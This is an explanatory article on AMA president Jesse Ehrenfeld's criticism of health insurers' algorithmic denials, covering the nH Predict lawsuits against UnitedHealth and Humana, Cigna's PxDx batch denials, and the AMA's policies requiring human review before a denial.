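# Jesse Ehrenfeld and the American Medical Association on insurers' use of algorithms to deny care

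## What Ehrenfeld said about insurers and their algorithms

Jesse Ehrenfeld is an American anesthesiologist who was president of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of physicians in the United States, from June 2023 to June 2024. During and after his term, he criticized how health insurers decide which treatments to pay for, and at least twice he criticized the software they use to make these decisions. His criticism is part of a wider dispute over algorithms in American health insurance that has since reached the federal courts.

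### How an insurer decides whether to pay

Prior authorization is an insurer's requirement that it approve a treatment before paying for it. The physician's office sends a request with the patient's records, and the insurer's staff or software compare it with the plan's coverage rules. Usually they assess medical necessity, meaning whether the patient's condition warrants the service under those rules. The insurer then approves the request, denies it or asks for more information. After a denial, the physician can often ask for a "peer-to-peer" call with a doctor who works for the insurer. The patient can also appeal, first to the insurer and then, in many cases, to an outside reviewer.

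After approving a patient's stay in a hospital or nursing facility, an insurer may keep reviewing during the stay whether to continue paying. This continued-stay review can end in a denial, with a notice that payment will stop on a certain date. Time then matters a great deal, because the patient may have to go home or start paying while an appeal is pending.

Insurers defend prior authorization as a way to control cost and quality, while physicians complain of delay and paperwork. At *Prior Authorization in Health Insurance*, a 2024 event held by the health policy research organization KFF, a panel debated whether the practice is needed to contain costs or is an excessive barrier to care.

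Much of the argument concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that deliver the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so within limits the insurer keeps more money when it spends less on care.

The AMA's positions on these issues come from its House of Delegates, which brings together some 190 state and specialty medical societies. As Ehrenfeld explained in Contemporary OB/GYN (2023), the delegates meet twice a year to debate and vote on AMA policy. The president speaks for that policy but does not write it alone. An AMA press release may therefore include the president's words, another officer's words and the association's own text, and news reports can easily mix them up.

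### From "used inappropriately" to "bots beating the bots"

Ehrenfeld is board-certified in informatics, the medical specialty that deals with health data and computer systems, and he co-chaired the AI standards committee of AAMI, a medical technology association. His first known statement on insurers' algorithms appeared in 2023, soon after he took office, in an AAMI question-and-answer piece in the trade magazine TechNation. The AMA's House of Delegates had just voted for more regulatory oversight of insurers' use of AI, and the interviewer asked what problem the policy addressed. Ehrenfeld answered that insurers were relying more and more on AI for prior authorization and claims processing, and that "when used inappropriately, AI can lead to improper denials." He wanted a fair process, based on clinical criteria, that "keeps humans in the loop" and includes reviewers with expertise in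 the service concerned. He named no insurer and did not say how often AI was used inappropriately.

For the rest of his presidency, Ehrenfeld often attacked prior authorization but said little about the software behind it. In *The Doctor is Out*, a speech at the National Press Club on October 25, Ehrenfeld (2023) called the process "overused, inefficient" and spoke of insurers that "inappropriately deny care" for treatments already in wide use. In November, in *Why It Has to Be Us* (2023), he told the House of Delegates that two large insurers, UnitedHealthcare and Cigna, had announced voluntary reforms, which he called "a huge victory" while adding that their significance remained to be seen. In his farewell speech in June 2024, printed in the American Medical Association's *With health care in crisis, AMA continues fighting for physicians*, he returned to delays that go on until patients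 give up on treatment. He did not mention insurers' algorithms in any of the three speeches.

In November 2023, the AMA released a set of principles on AI. The announcement, *AMA issues new principles for AI development, deployment & use*, includes a passage on payers, the organizations that pay for care, urging that automated systems not reduce access to needed care or eliminate human review. This passage is the association's text, though a reader could easily attribute it to Ehrenfeld. In his own quoted statement in the release, he spoke generally, saying that AI has "immense potential" in diagnosis and treatment and carries ethical considerations and risks that demand oversight. He did not mention insurers' denials.

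In a January 2024 interview, the American Medical Association's *CMS prior authorization final rule explained with AMA President Jesse M. Ehrenfeld* (2024), Ehrenfeld complained that physicians often do not learn why a request was denied and may then wait weeks or months for a peer-to-peer consultation. He mentioned a physician colleague in Florida whose father's insurer kept refusing a service the colleague considered necessary. In another 2024 interview, the American Medical Association's *AMA President Jesse Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, talks burnout, telehealth and augmented intelligence*, the outgoing president spoke of the "shady practices" of many payers, though he did not tie them to AI. Later in the interview, he said that humans must be able to intervene when AI makes clinical decisions, which is why the AMA prefers the name "augmented intelligence."

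MedCity News' *Why One Leader Is Calling Out Insurers' Inaction on Prior Authorization* reported remarks that Ehrenfeld made at a Chicago conference in May 2025, when he was the AMA's immediate past president. He said that dozens of companies were building AI tools to fight denials while payers "are using automated tools to deny care." He described the result as "the bots beating the bots" and said the industry's effort would be better spent reforming the underlying process. He singled out Medicare Advantage plans for some of the worst abuses. He also said that the AMA had worked out principles for prior authorization with medical directors from most of the major insurers, and that the payers had then "completely ignored them."

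Ehrenfeld's 2023 statement was conditional, but he now said "we know" that insurers were using such tools to deny care. In the same sentence, he cited "reports in the media" as his basis. He did not cite AMA data or cases from his own practice.

Ehrenfeld did not reject prior authorization. "There is a place for these tools," he said in the Chicago interview, and the context suggests he meant prior authorization requirements, which he considered overused and badly implemented. He accepted the use of software in other remarks. In the January 2024 interview, he welcomed a federal rule that would build electronic prior authorization into physicians' record systems, and he called the automation "much needed." Such automation speeds up the request and the answer without necessarily making the decision. Robeznieks reported in *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes* that,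 at a Stanford symposium the same year, Ehrenfeld listed "fighting for prior authorization approvals" among the office tasks for which doctors already used AI and called such systems "useful to some degree."

Ehrenfeld is not known to have commented on the lawsuits over nH Predict, the software in the best-known litigation on this subject, and he did not name the tool or the suits in any of these speeches and interviews. He has made no known statement on insurers' algorithms since May 2025. Axios (2026) reported that he became global chief medical officer of Aidoc, a clinical AI company, in January 2026. The job gives him a professional interest in physicians' acceptance of medical AI, but he made all the statements above before he took it.

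### What stands behind the claim of automated denials

Ehrenfeld did not say which media reports he meant. One obvious candidate is an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which the AMA cited when it announced its new policy in June 2023. According to the AMA's *AMA adopts policy calling for more oversight of AI in prior authorization*, ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 under a review process that used AI, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If he meant that sort of case, "using automated tools to deny care" is a fair but loose description, because doctors issued the denials and the software apparently allowed them to do so almost without looking.

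The phrase could mean several things. A program might reject requests by itself, recommend rejections for a clinician to approve, or only sort requests for staff to read. Evidence that insurers use AI does not show which of these is happening. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* cites a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, in which 84% of 93 large health insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose. That makes it very likely that a given large insurer uses AI somewhere in its business, but it is not a rate of denial. Ehrenfeld's claim about bots on the physicians' side is easier to confirm, because the same article describes physicians increasingly using AI to prepare coverage requests and appeal denials.

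Jennifer Oliva, a law professor whose argument appears in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026), notes that insurers and developers treat coverage algorithms as trade secrets, which keeps outside researchers from validating them. This secrecy is a reason someone in Ehrenfeld's position would have to rely on journalists. Oliva expects an algorithm designed to lower spending to deny or delay care. Her expectation is reasonable, but she infers it from incentives, and the secrecy makes it hard to check. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), says AI could speed up care by automatically approving clear cases, or could reproduce unjust patterns of denial from the past.

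### What physicians report

The AMA's main evidence comes from its own surveys of physicians. For the edition released in February 2025, it polled 1,000 practicing physicians, 400 in primary care and 600 specialists, according to Medical Economics (2025). The American Medical Association's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials* reports that 61% were concerned that health plans' use of AI was increasing denials. The release quotes Ehrenfeld's successor, Bruce Scott, who went further than Ehrenfeld had by charging that insurers use automated systems for batch denials with little or no human review.

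The 61% figure measures physicians' worry. Physicians usually cannot tell whether software played a part in a denial, and the AMA's wording covers harm "now and into the future," so a respondent could agree out of fear of future harm. In the same survey, 75% said that denials had risen over the previous five years. Physicians see denials in their own offices, but this answer relies on memory and does not separate AI from other causes. To measure an algorithm's effect, a researcher would need insurers' records to compare denials for similar patients with and without the tool.

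The surveys are better evidence on workload, because physicians and their staff experience it directly. MedCity News paraphrased Ehrenfeld in 2025 as saying that prior authorization takes dozens of hours per physician per week. The AMA's survey figure, released three months earlier, was only 13 hours of physician and staff time combined, for 39 requests. The figure in his National Press Club speech, "two business days," was much closer.

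His charge against Medicare Advantage gets only indirect support. When the AMA asked physicians to rate insurers, 72% rated the burden from UnitedHealthcare as high or extremely high, and 64% said the same of Humana. These were the two largest sellers of Medicare Advantage plans at the time. But UnitedHealthcare also covers millions of working-age people, and the ratings do not separate one line of business from another. Cigna's figure was 55%, so the spread between companies is moderate.

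In an earlier release, the American Medical Association's *Survey*, Jack Resneck, then the association's chair-elect, said that "insurers eventually authorize most requests." He objected to the paperwork and phone calls needed to get that approval. Ehrenfeld's stories of patients who give up fit that account, since a patient can lose a treatment to delay without any final denial.

### Whether insurers ignored what they had agreed

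The agreement Ehrenfeld described in Chicago matches a consensus statement that the AMA signed in January 2018 with national organizations of pharmacists, medical groups, hospitals and health insurers. The statement set out five areas for reform, including more selective use of prior authorization and protection for patients in the middle of a treatment. His claim that the payers "completely ignored" it is too strong by his own account, because in his farewell speech a year earlier he had welcomed the news that UnitedHealthcare and Cigna had each cut the volume of their prior authorization requirements by at least 20%.

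However, in the survey released in February 2025, only 16% of physicians who worked with UnitedHealthcare, and the same share of those who worked with Cigna, said that those cuts had reduced the number of prior authorizations they completed for the company. The companies did cut the number of services that need approval, but an ordinary practice would notice little difference if doctors seldom ordered those services or the insurers seldom refused to pay for them. So the weaker form of Ehrenfeld's complaint is correct, in that insurers acted on parts of the agreement but most doctors could not see the effect.

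Insurers including UnitedHealthcare, Humana and Cigna made a new set of promises in June 2025, a month after his interview. About 60 insurers took part, according to Word & Brown's *Doctors Skeptical of Insurers' Pledges to Rein in Prior Authorization*, a broker's newsletter. They promised to standardize electronic requests by the end of 2026, require approval for fewer services, answer more requests in real time, and honor a previous insurer's approvals for a time after a patient changes plans. They also said that medical professionals would continue to review requests denied on clinical grounds.

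Insurers say their work to ease prior authorization is on course. Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth* describes payers publicizing their progress. Healthcare Dive reports that insurers led by their trade groups, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, also agreed to align the data they require for some common services, which they expect to speed up decisions and replace paper and fax.

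The AMA surveyed physicians about the pledge in December 2025 and published the results in May 2026. Texas Medical Association's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers' Pledge* reports that the survey asked 600 specialists and 400 primary care doctors 44 questions. Only 33% believed that the pledge would make a meaningful difference. An earlier promise had disappointed these physicians, and they were predicting the pledge's effect before the first major deadline had passed, so their answers don't show that the pledge failed.

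Insurers had promised clinician review from June 2025 onward. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 24% of physicians said appropriately qualified clinicians consistently reviewed denials based on medical necessity, and 16% said the doctors they reached in peer-to-peer calls were consistently appropriately qualified. The second figure deserves more weight because a physician on such a call can judge whether the insurer's doctor knows the specialty, whereas a denial letter may reveal little about who read the file. But the two sides may be applying different standards. The insurers promised a licensed and qualified clinician, and a surgeon whose request a licensed family doctor turned down could truthfully tell the AMA that the reviewer was not appropriately qualified.

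## How nH Predict works and what the lawsuits have established

Two federal lawsuits are about who examines a patient's case before an insurer denies care. Both involve nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after a hospital stay. This post-acute care includes some services at home and stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. naviHealth developed the program and manages post-acute care for several Medicare Advantage insurers. It started doing this for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth the next year for $2.5 billion.

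### From patient records to a coverage decision

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth say in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. The method for identifying similar patients is not public, and UnitedHealth has resisted the plaintiffs' requests for documents about the program's design.

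UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026) describes the later steps in detail. The program produces a report that estimates how long the patient will stay in the facility, how much therapy they will need there and how much physical function they may regain. It also estimates the patient's risk of returning to the hospital and the help they will need after discharge.

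naviHealth's care coordinators, who are licensed health professionals such as nurses or physical therapists, use the estimates in this report to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety devices. The estimates also help them set the date of the next medical necessity review. By that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators may not deny care. naviHealth has about 2,000 of them, of whom some 1,500 work on continued-stay reviews and 460 on prior authorization.

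naviHealth has about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians. UnitedHealth says that only they issue denials for lack of medical necessity, and that they check each patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict.

This is the company's account, which its lawyers presented to limit the documents it would have to hand over. Even if the account is fully accurate, the program could still affect denials. A physician can end coverage of a stay only after someone reviews it, so an estimate that leads a coordinator to schedule an earlier review also creates an earlier chance of a denial. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgment. There are about 16 coordinators for each medical director, but this ratio does not show how careful the physicians are, because the time they have for each case depends on how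 many cases the coordinators refer.

UnitedHealth goes further on prior authorization, saying that medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny these requests and that coordinators stopped using it for them in May 2023. It admits that it denied prior authorization for skilled nursing care for one plaintiff, William Hull, on July 24, 2023. But by its account, the program was no longer used for such requests by then and could have played no part in the decision.

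### What the plaintiffs allege about staff targets

The plaintiffs say that the program makes the decisions in practice. They allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep stays in skilled nursing facilities within 1% of the predicted length, and that it disciplined or fired employees who departed from the predictions. They cite a November 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT. Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of insurers, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) that the 1% target was for 2023 and appeared in naviHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

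For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Nobody could manage individual discharges that precisely, so the target probably referred to an average over many patients. A coordinator could then have let one patient stay longer if others left early, but would still have had a reason to end stays near the predicted date.

The two accounts could both be accurate, because UnitedHealth describes the physicians' authority to deny care, while STAT described the pressure on the people who decide which cases reach those physicians, and when. Internal records could show how often medical directors approve the cases they receive, how long they spend on each, and how often coverage ends on the predicted date. The plaintiffs have also asked for records of employees' pay and discipline, which UnitedHealth called irrelevant and burdensome to produce.

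The plaintiffs' argument about length of stay is weaker. They say patients rarely stay in a nursing home for more than 14 days before payment denials begin, although their plans typically allow up to 100. The 100 days are a maximum, and many patients recover sooner, so a short stay is evidence of a wrongful denial only if the patient still needed the care.

### Gene Lokken's case

The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin. According to the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), he broke his leg and ankle in a fall at home in May 2022. He went from the hospital to a nursing facility, where he spent a month without physical activity while the fractures healed. In late June his orthopedic doctor allowed him to put weight on the leg, and he began physical therapy in the following weeks. UnitedHealthcare covered his care from July 1 to July 20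 and then stopped, saying that more days in the facility "are not medically necessary." He and his family appealed without success. According to Potter, they paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In its latest response, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken was hospitalized, that medical records show the fractures, and that he had physical therapy in early July. It also admits that it did not cover the services he received after the denial and that there were appeals on his behalf. It disputes the allegation that it failed to review his therapy records. It says it does not know enough to admit or deny most details of his recovery, which has the legal effect of denying them.

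The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to end or refuse coverage in all their cases, including Lokken's. The company denies this, and the claim has not yet been proven. A report from the program predicting his discharge around July 20 would be much stronger evidence. His case also shows a risk of basing forecasts on earlier patients. Lokken could not start walking again for weeks, so a forecast based on people who began therapy at once would have been too short for him. We don't know whether the program accounted for his delay.

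### What the "90% error rate" measures

Both versions of the complaint begin by alleging that UnitedHealth knows its AI model "has a 90% error rate." Later in the complaint, the plaintiffs say that over 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by federal administrative law judges. They say this "upon information and belief," which means they believe it but do not know it first-hand. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the widely repeated 90% figure can only be the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and does not measure the accuracy of the program's predictions.

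The plaintiffs' figures are consistent with any error rate from 0.18% to 99.98%. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. By those figures, patients appeal 20 of them and win 18. Nobody has checked the other 9,980. If all of those were correct, the insurer was wrong in 18 cases, and if none were, it was wrong in 9,998.

Appealed denials are also a poor sample of all denials. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the insurer look worse than it is. But some of them are too ill to appeal or do not understand the denial, as the plaintiffs emphasize. An appeal may also succeed because of records the insurer did not have at first. And an appeal tests the insurer's decision, not nH Predict's estimate of the length of stay. To measure the program's error, a researcher would have to compare that estimate with the number of days the patient needed.

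The plaintiffs took the 0.2% figure from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, which mostly cover people under 65, so it doesn't describe Medicare Advantage. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

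| Of 10,000 denials | Plaintiffs' figures | Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | about 1,200 |
| Reversed on appeal | 18 | more than 960 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | about 8,800 |

The 2023 figures are better evidence that insurers deny care they should cover, because insurers or outside reviewers reversed almost one denial in ten. But the figures combine all Medicare Advantage insurers and every service that requires prior authorization. They do not cover decisions to end a stay like Lokken's or show whether an algorithm played any part. UnitedHealth Group responded that the plaintiffs' 90% figure appears to describe the whole market, and denied that over 80% of its own prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal.

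The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth asks for new medical records as soon as a patient wins an appeal, so that it can start the process again. UnitedHealth denies this too.

### What the Senate report found about post-acute denials

The insurers' own denial rates are a more direct measure of what happened to patients. *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives these rates for the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied post-acute requests at about three times their overall denial rate, and Humana did so at more than 16 times its overall rate.

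The AMA's figure of denials "16 times higher" matches this Humana comparison. It compares one kind of care with all the services for which Humana required approval that year, not decisions made with AI and without it. A ratio this large can also reflect a very low overall rate, if an insurer requires approval for many routine services and grants nearly all of them.

UnitedHealthcare's increase is more suggestive, because its denial rate doubled in the years after naviHealth took over the work. However, naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes in the same years. The Senate figures also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth does not use nH Predict, and they cover prior authorization, where the company says its physicians never relied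 on the program. The data therefore show that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter about post-acute care, but they cannot separate nH Predict's effect from the other changes.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Lokken's estate and a second family sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The April 2024 amended complaint has eight named plaintiffs and seven claims. On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the claims because the Medicare Act preempts, or overrides, the state laws on which they rest. Deciding them would have required him to judge whether patients were entitled to more care or whether the clinical decisions were reasonable.

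The claims for breach of contract and the implied duty of good faith survived. They rest on a promise in the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a plan's terms, that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make coverage decisions. A court can decide whether UnitedHealthcare kept that promise without deciding how much care anyone needed. The judge refused UnitedHealth's request for reconsideration, but in June 2025 he confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the terms in the Evidence of Coverage.

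This limits what the case can establish. The plaintiffs could win by showing that software replaced the promised staff, even if many denials were medically correct, and they could lose if qualified people made the decisions, even if many patients went without care they needed. The promise mentions clinical staff as well as physicians, so a nurse who made a real judgment might satisfy it.

UnitedHealth then tried to narrow discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that the company wanted to start with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. In her September 8 *Order* (2025), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to split discovery. By February 2026 the company had produced over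 5,500 documents, but the plaintiffs wanted more, including material on government investigations, the purchase of naviHealth and the company's "AI Review Board."

On March 9, 2026, the court granted part of the plaintiffs' request. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, described the order as giving them broad access to UnitedHealth's AI-driven claims processes. The company had until April 29 to comply, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (2026). The order lets the plaintiffs test UnitedHealth's account against its internal records but does not decide whether that account is true.

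The plaintiffs say that they overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review it promised. In August 2026 the two sides argued over whether UnitedHealth could respond with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. If the doctrine applies to Medicare Advantage premiums, it could leave the plaintiffs with little or no compensation even if they prove a breach. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defenses had passed over a year earlier. UnitedHealth replied that it had not understood their theory of damages well enough to raise the defense in time.

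The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Judge Elkins allowed the new defense on September 1. UnitedHealth added it to its answer three days later. She decided only that the company may raise the defense, and its validity is still undecided.

The court's next major decision is whether to certify a class, which would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. UnitedHealth argues that the claims depend on the facts of each patient's case, so the plaintiffs will need evidence of a common practice. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the certification motion and called for the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. These dates have probably changed, because at the September hearing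 Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for later steps. Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on September 18.

### Barrows v. Humana

Members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans filed a similar suit in Kentucky in December 2023. They allege that Humana replaced individual review with nH Predict and disciplined employees who departed from its output. According to McKnight's, a news outlet for the long-term care industry, Humana called the claims false and argued that patients must first complete Medicare's appeals process. The plaintiffs admit they did not complete it, but allege that Humana agrees to pay once a case approaches the last stage, so that no one ever finishes the process or examines the program.

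On August 15, 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let part of the case proceed (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings reasoned that the contract claims concern how Humana made decisions and what members paid for, and that a court can resolve them without reviewing any particular denial. The plaintiffs even bring these claims on behalf of members who never requested care. At this stage she had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how Humana used the program.

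Four of the eight claims against Humana survived. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025) lists them as fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith. The Minnesota court had dismissed the unjust enrichment claim against UnitedHealth, so the two courts disagree about how much of this dispute state law can govern.

The Kentucky case is on a slightly earlier timetable. In July 2026, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to seek class certification and Humana until January 13, 2027, to respond (*Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs' final reply is due in April 2027, so a decision on the class is unlikely before then.

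## The human review the AMA demands before a denial

The AMA's demand for human review predates the lawsuits over nH Predict. It arose from a dispute over a much simpler system that Cigna used to refuse payment for routine tests patients had already had.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who had spent years finding savings for insurers, developed it with his team more than a decade earlier. They listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would accept each test or procedure. The software checked each claim against this list and, if the procedure and diagnosis did not match, sent it to one of Cigna's medical directors for denial.

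Former Cigna doctors said that they signed these denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors signed over 300,000 denials this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

One patient was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. In a letter with a medical director's signature, Cigna said the test was not medically necessary. The same director denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Such a signature identifies the doctor responsible for a denial but is not evidence that the doctor examined the patient's record.

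Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody loses care, because the review comes after treatment. Cigna's lawyers said in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate, but they did not offer another. They said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial, but did not say the directors read the patient's medical record.

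Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm." Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes a company statement that PxDx does not run on AI. Software that checks claims against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. But Cigna is probably right about AI, if the term means software that learns from data, so the case that prompted the AMA's policy on insurers' AI may not have involved AI. This matters little for the policy's reasoning, since a doctor can approve a program's output without reading the file just as easily when the program is simple as when it is sophisticated.

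### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that Cigna used its PxDx system to decide whether care was medically necessary, although their health plans stated that a medical director would do so. Cigna answered that doctors made the decisions, because they used the system to issue denials.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading of the plans in March 2025. He wrote in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna could not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." This is the clearest judicial support so far for the AMA's view that a formal sign-off is not enough. But he was deciding only whether the case could continue, and had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was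 true. The parties still dispute what Cigna's doctors looked at.

The ruling also went against the plaintiffs on two important points. The judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to coverage. He also found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had testified that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had none, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider problem in such lawsuits, because insurers can deny that an algorithm handled a claim and patients have trouble proving otherwise.

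By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs seek class certification by October 29 and file their last brief on it in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar class action in Connecticut, Snyder v. Cigna, shares witnesses and document searches with this case.

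### The policy of June 2023

Seven national specialty societies cited the Cigna figures in a resolution at the AMA's annual meeting in June 2023, according to the AMA. The House of Delegates responded with policy D-480.956, which commits the association to seek more oversight of insurers' use of AI, both for prior authorization and for claims after treatment. The policy sets three conditions for a fair process:

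- The insurer uses accurate, current clinical criteria that come from specialty societies' guidelines and peer-reviewed research.
- The reviewers have expertise in the service and no incentive to deny it.
- A human examines the patient's records before a denial.

PxDx, as ProPublica described it, clearly fails the third condition. Cigna could argue that it meets the first, because it says its coverage policies rest on peer-reviewed evidence. The second is harder to judge. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared. These scorecards reward speed more directly than denial, but they may have much the same effect if signing the denial is the quickest way to clear a case.

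### What the AMA added in 2024

In November 2023, the AMA's Board of Trustees approved the AI principles that Ehrenfeld announced, which included a section on payers. The House of Delegates considered a report based on the principles in June 2024 and adopted a revised version as policy on November 12. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* gives the full text. The policy commits the AMA to argue for these rules, but no insurer has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

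The new policy says payers should base decisions on the particular patient's needs, not on algorithms developed from "similar" or "like" patients. This is meant to prevent the kind of error Lokken's family alleges, in which a payer relies on a forecast for typical patients to end the care of someone who recovers more slowly. Taken literally, the rule goes too far, because clinical guidelines also rest on evidence from similar patients. The AMA itself asks payers to cite peer-reviewed studies of how well their systems' predictions match patients' outcomes, which would be pointless if payers could never use those predictions. A more workable rule would let payers consider a forecast but not base a decision on it alone.

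If a system recommends limiting or denying care, the payer must automatically refer the case to a physician before the decision is final. The physician must hold an unrestricted license in the state where the patient would receive the care and belong to the specialty that usually treats the condition or provides the service. The same rule applies on appeal. This is stricter than the 2023 policy, which also accepted other health professionals with relevant expertise. The rule is meant to prevent denials that nobody qualified has considered and reviews by people who are licensed but don't know the field.

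But UnitedHealth could avoid the rule by saying that nH Predict's estimate of a patient's length of stay is not a recommendation to deny care. A coordinator could then schedule a review near the predicted end of the stay without triggering the referral. The policy would be stronger if it covered any output that affects when or whether a payer reviews a case.

The treating physician must also have the chance to discuss the case with the deciding physician before a denial. These peer-to-peer calls often come only after a denial, but an earlier one could supply facts missing from the request. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* found that language models recommended a particular tissue graft far more often when the prompt included details of the tumor and the surgeon's reasons for preferring that graft. Leaving out the surgeon's reasoning can therefore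 change a recommendation, but the study does not show that including it led to better ones, because the added text included the surgeon's choice of operation.

The AMA wants payers to tell patients and physicians, in language that is easy to understand, when they use automated systems. The case of Randall Rentsch, one of the two remaining plaintiffs against Cigna, shows why the wording matters. A denial letter he received in 2016 mentioned PxDx, but he says he didn't learn that Cigna had used it on his claims until he read ProPublica's article in 2023. The judge dismissed two of his three legal claims as too late, partly because of that letter.

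Payers should also disclose where their training data came from and which patients it describes, so that others can look for bias. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that AI trained on past coverage decisions could "replicate a bad human system." To detect this problem, outsiders would need to know whether the system was trained on patients' recoveries or on the insurer's earlier denials, because patients' age, race and sex would not reveal it.

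Finally, the AMA wants regular audits and public figures for each system's approvals, denials and appeals, broken down by patient group. These would reveal changes that no single patient could detect. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It had been paying for the test without review, and its staff estimated the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Published figures would have shown the jump, but not whether the denials were wrong. Muney says PxDx was meant to stop payment for unneeded or even harmful care, so an auditor would have to read a sample of the patients' records to judge the denials.

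The AMA accepts automation that speeds up approvals, standardizes requests or cuts paperwork. It also says automated decisions may suit some simple, low-risk care if there are clear guidelines. Marilyn Heine, an AMA trustee, said in 2023 that AI could be "a positive step" for prior authorization, but that the real solution was to require approval for fewer services.

### Whether a human reviewer would catch the errors

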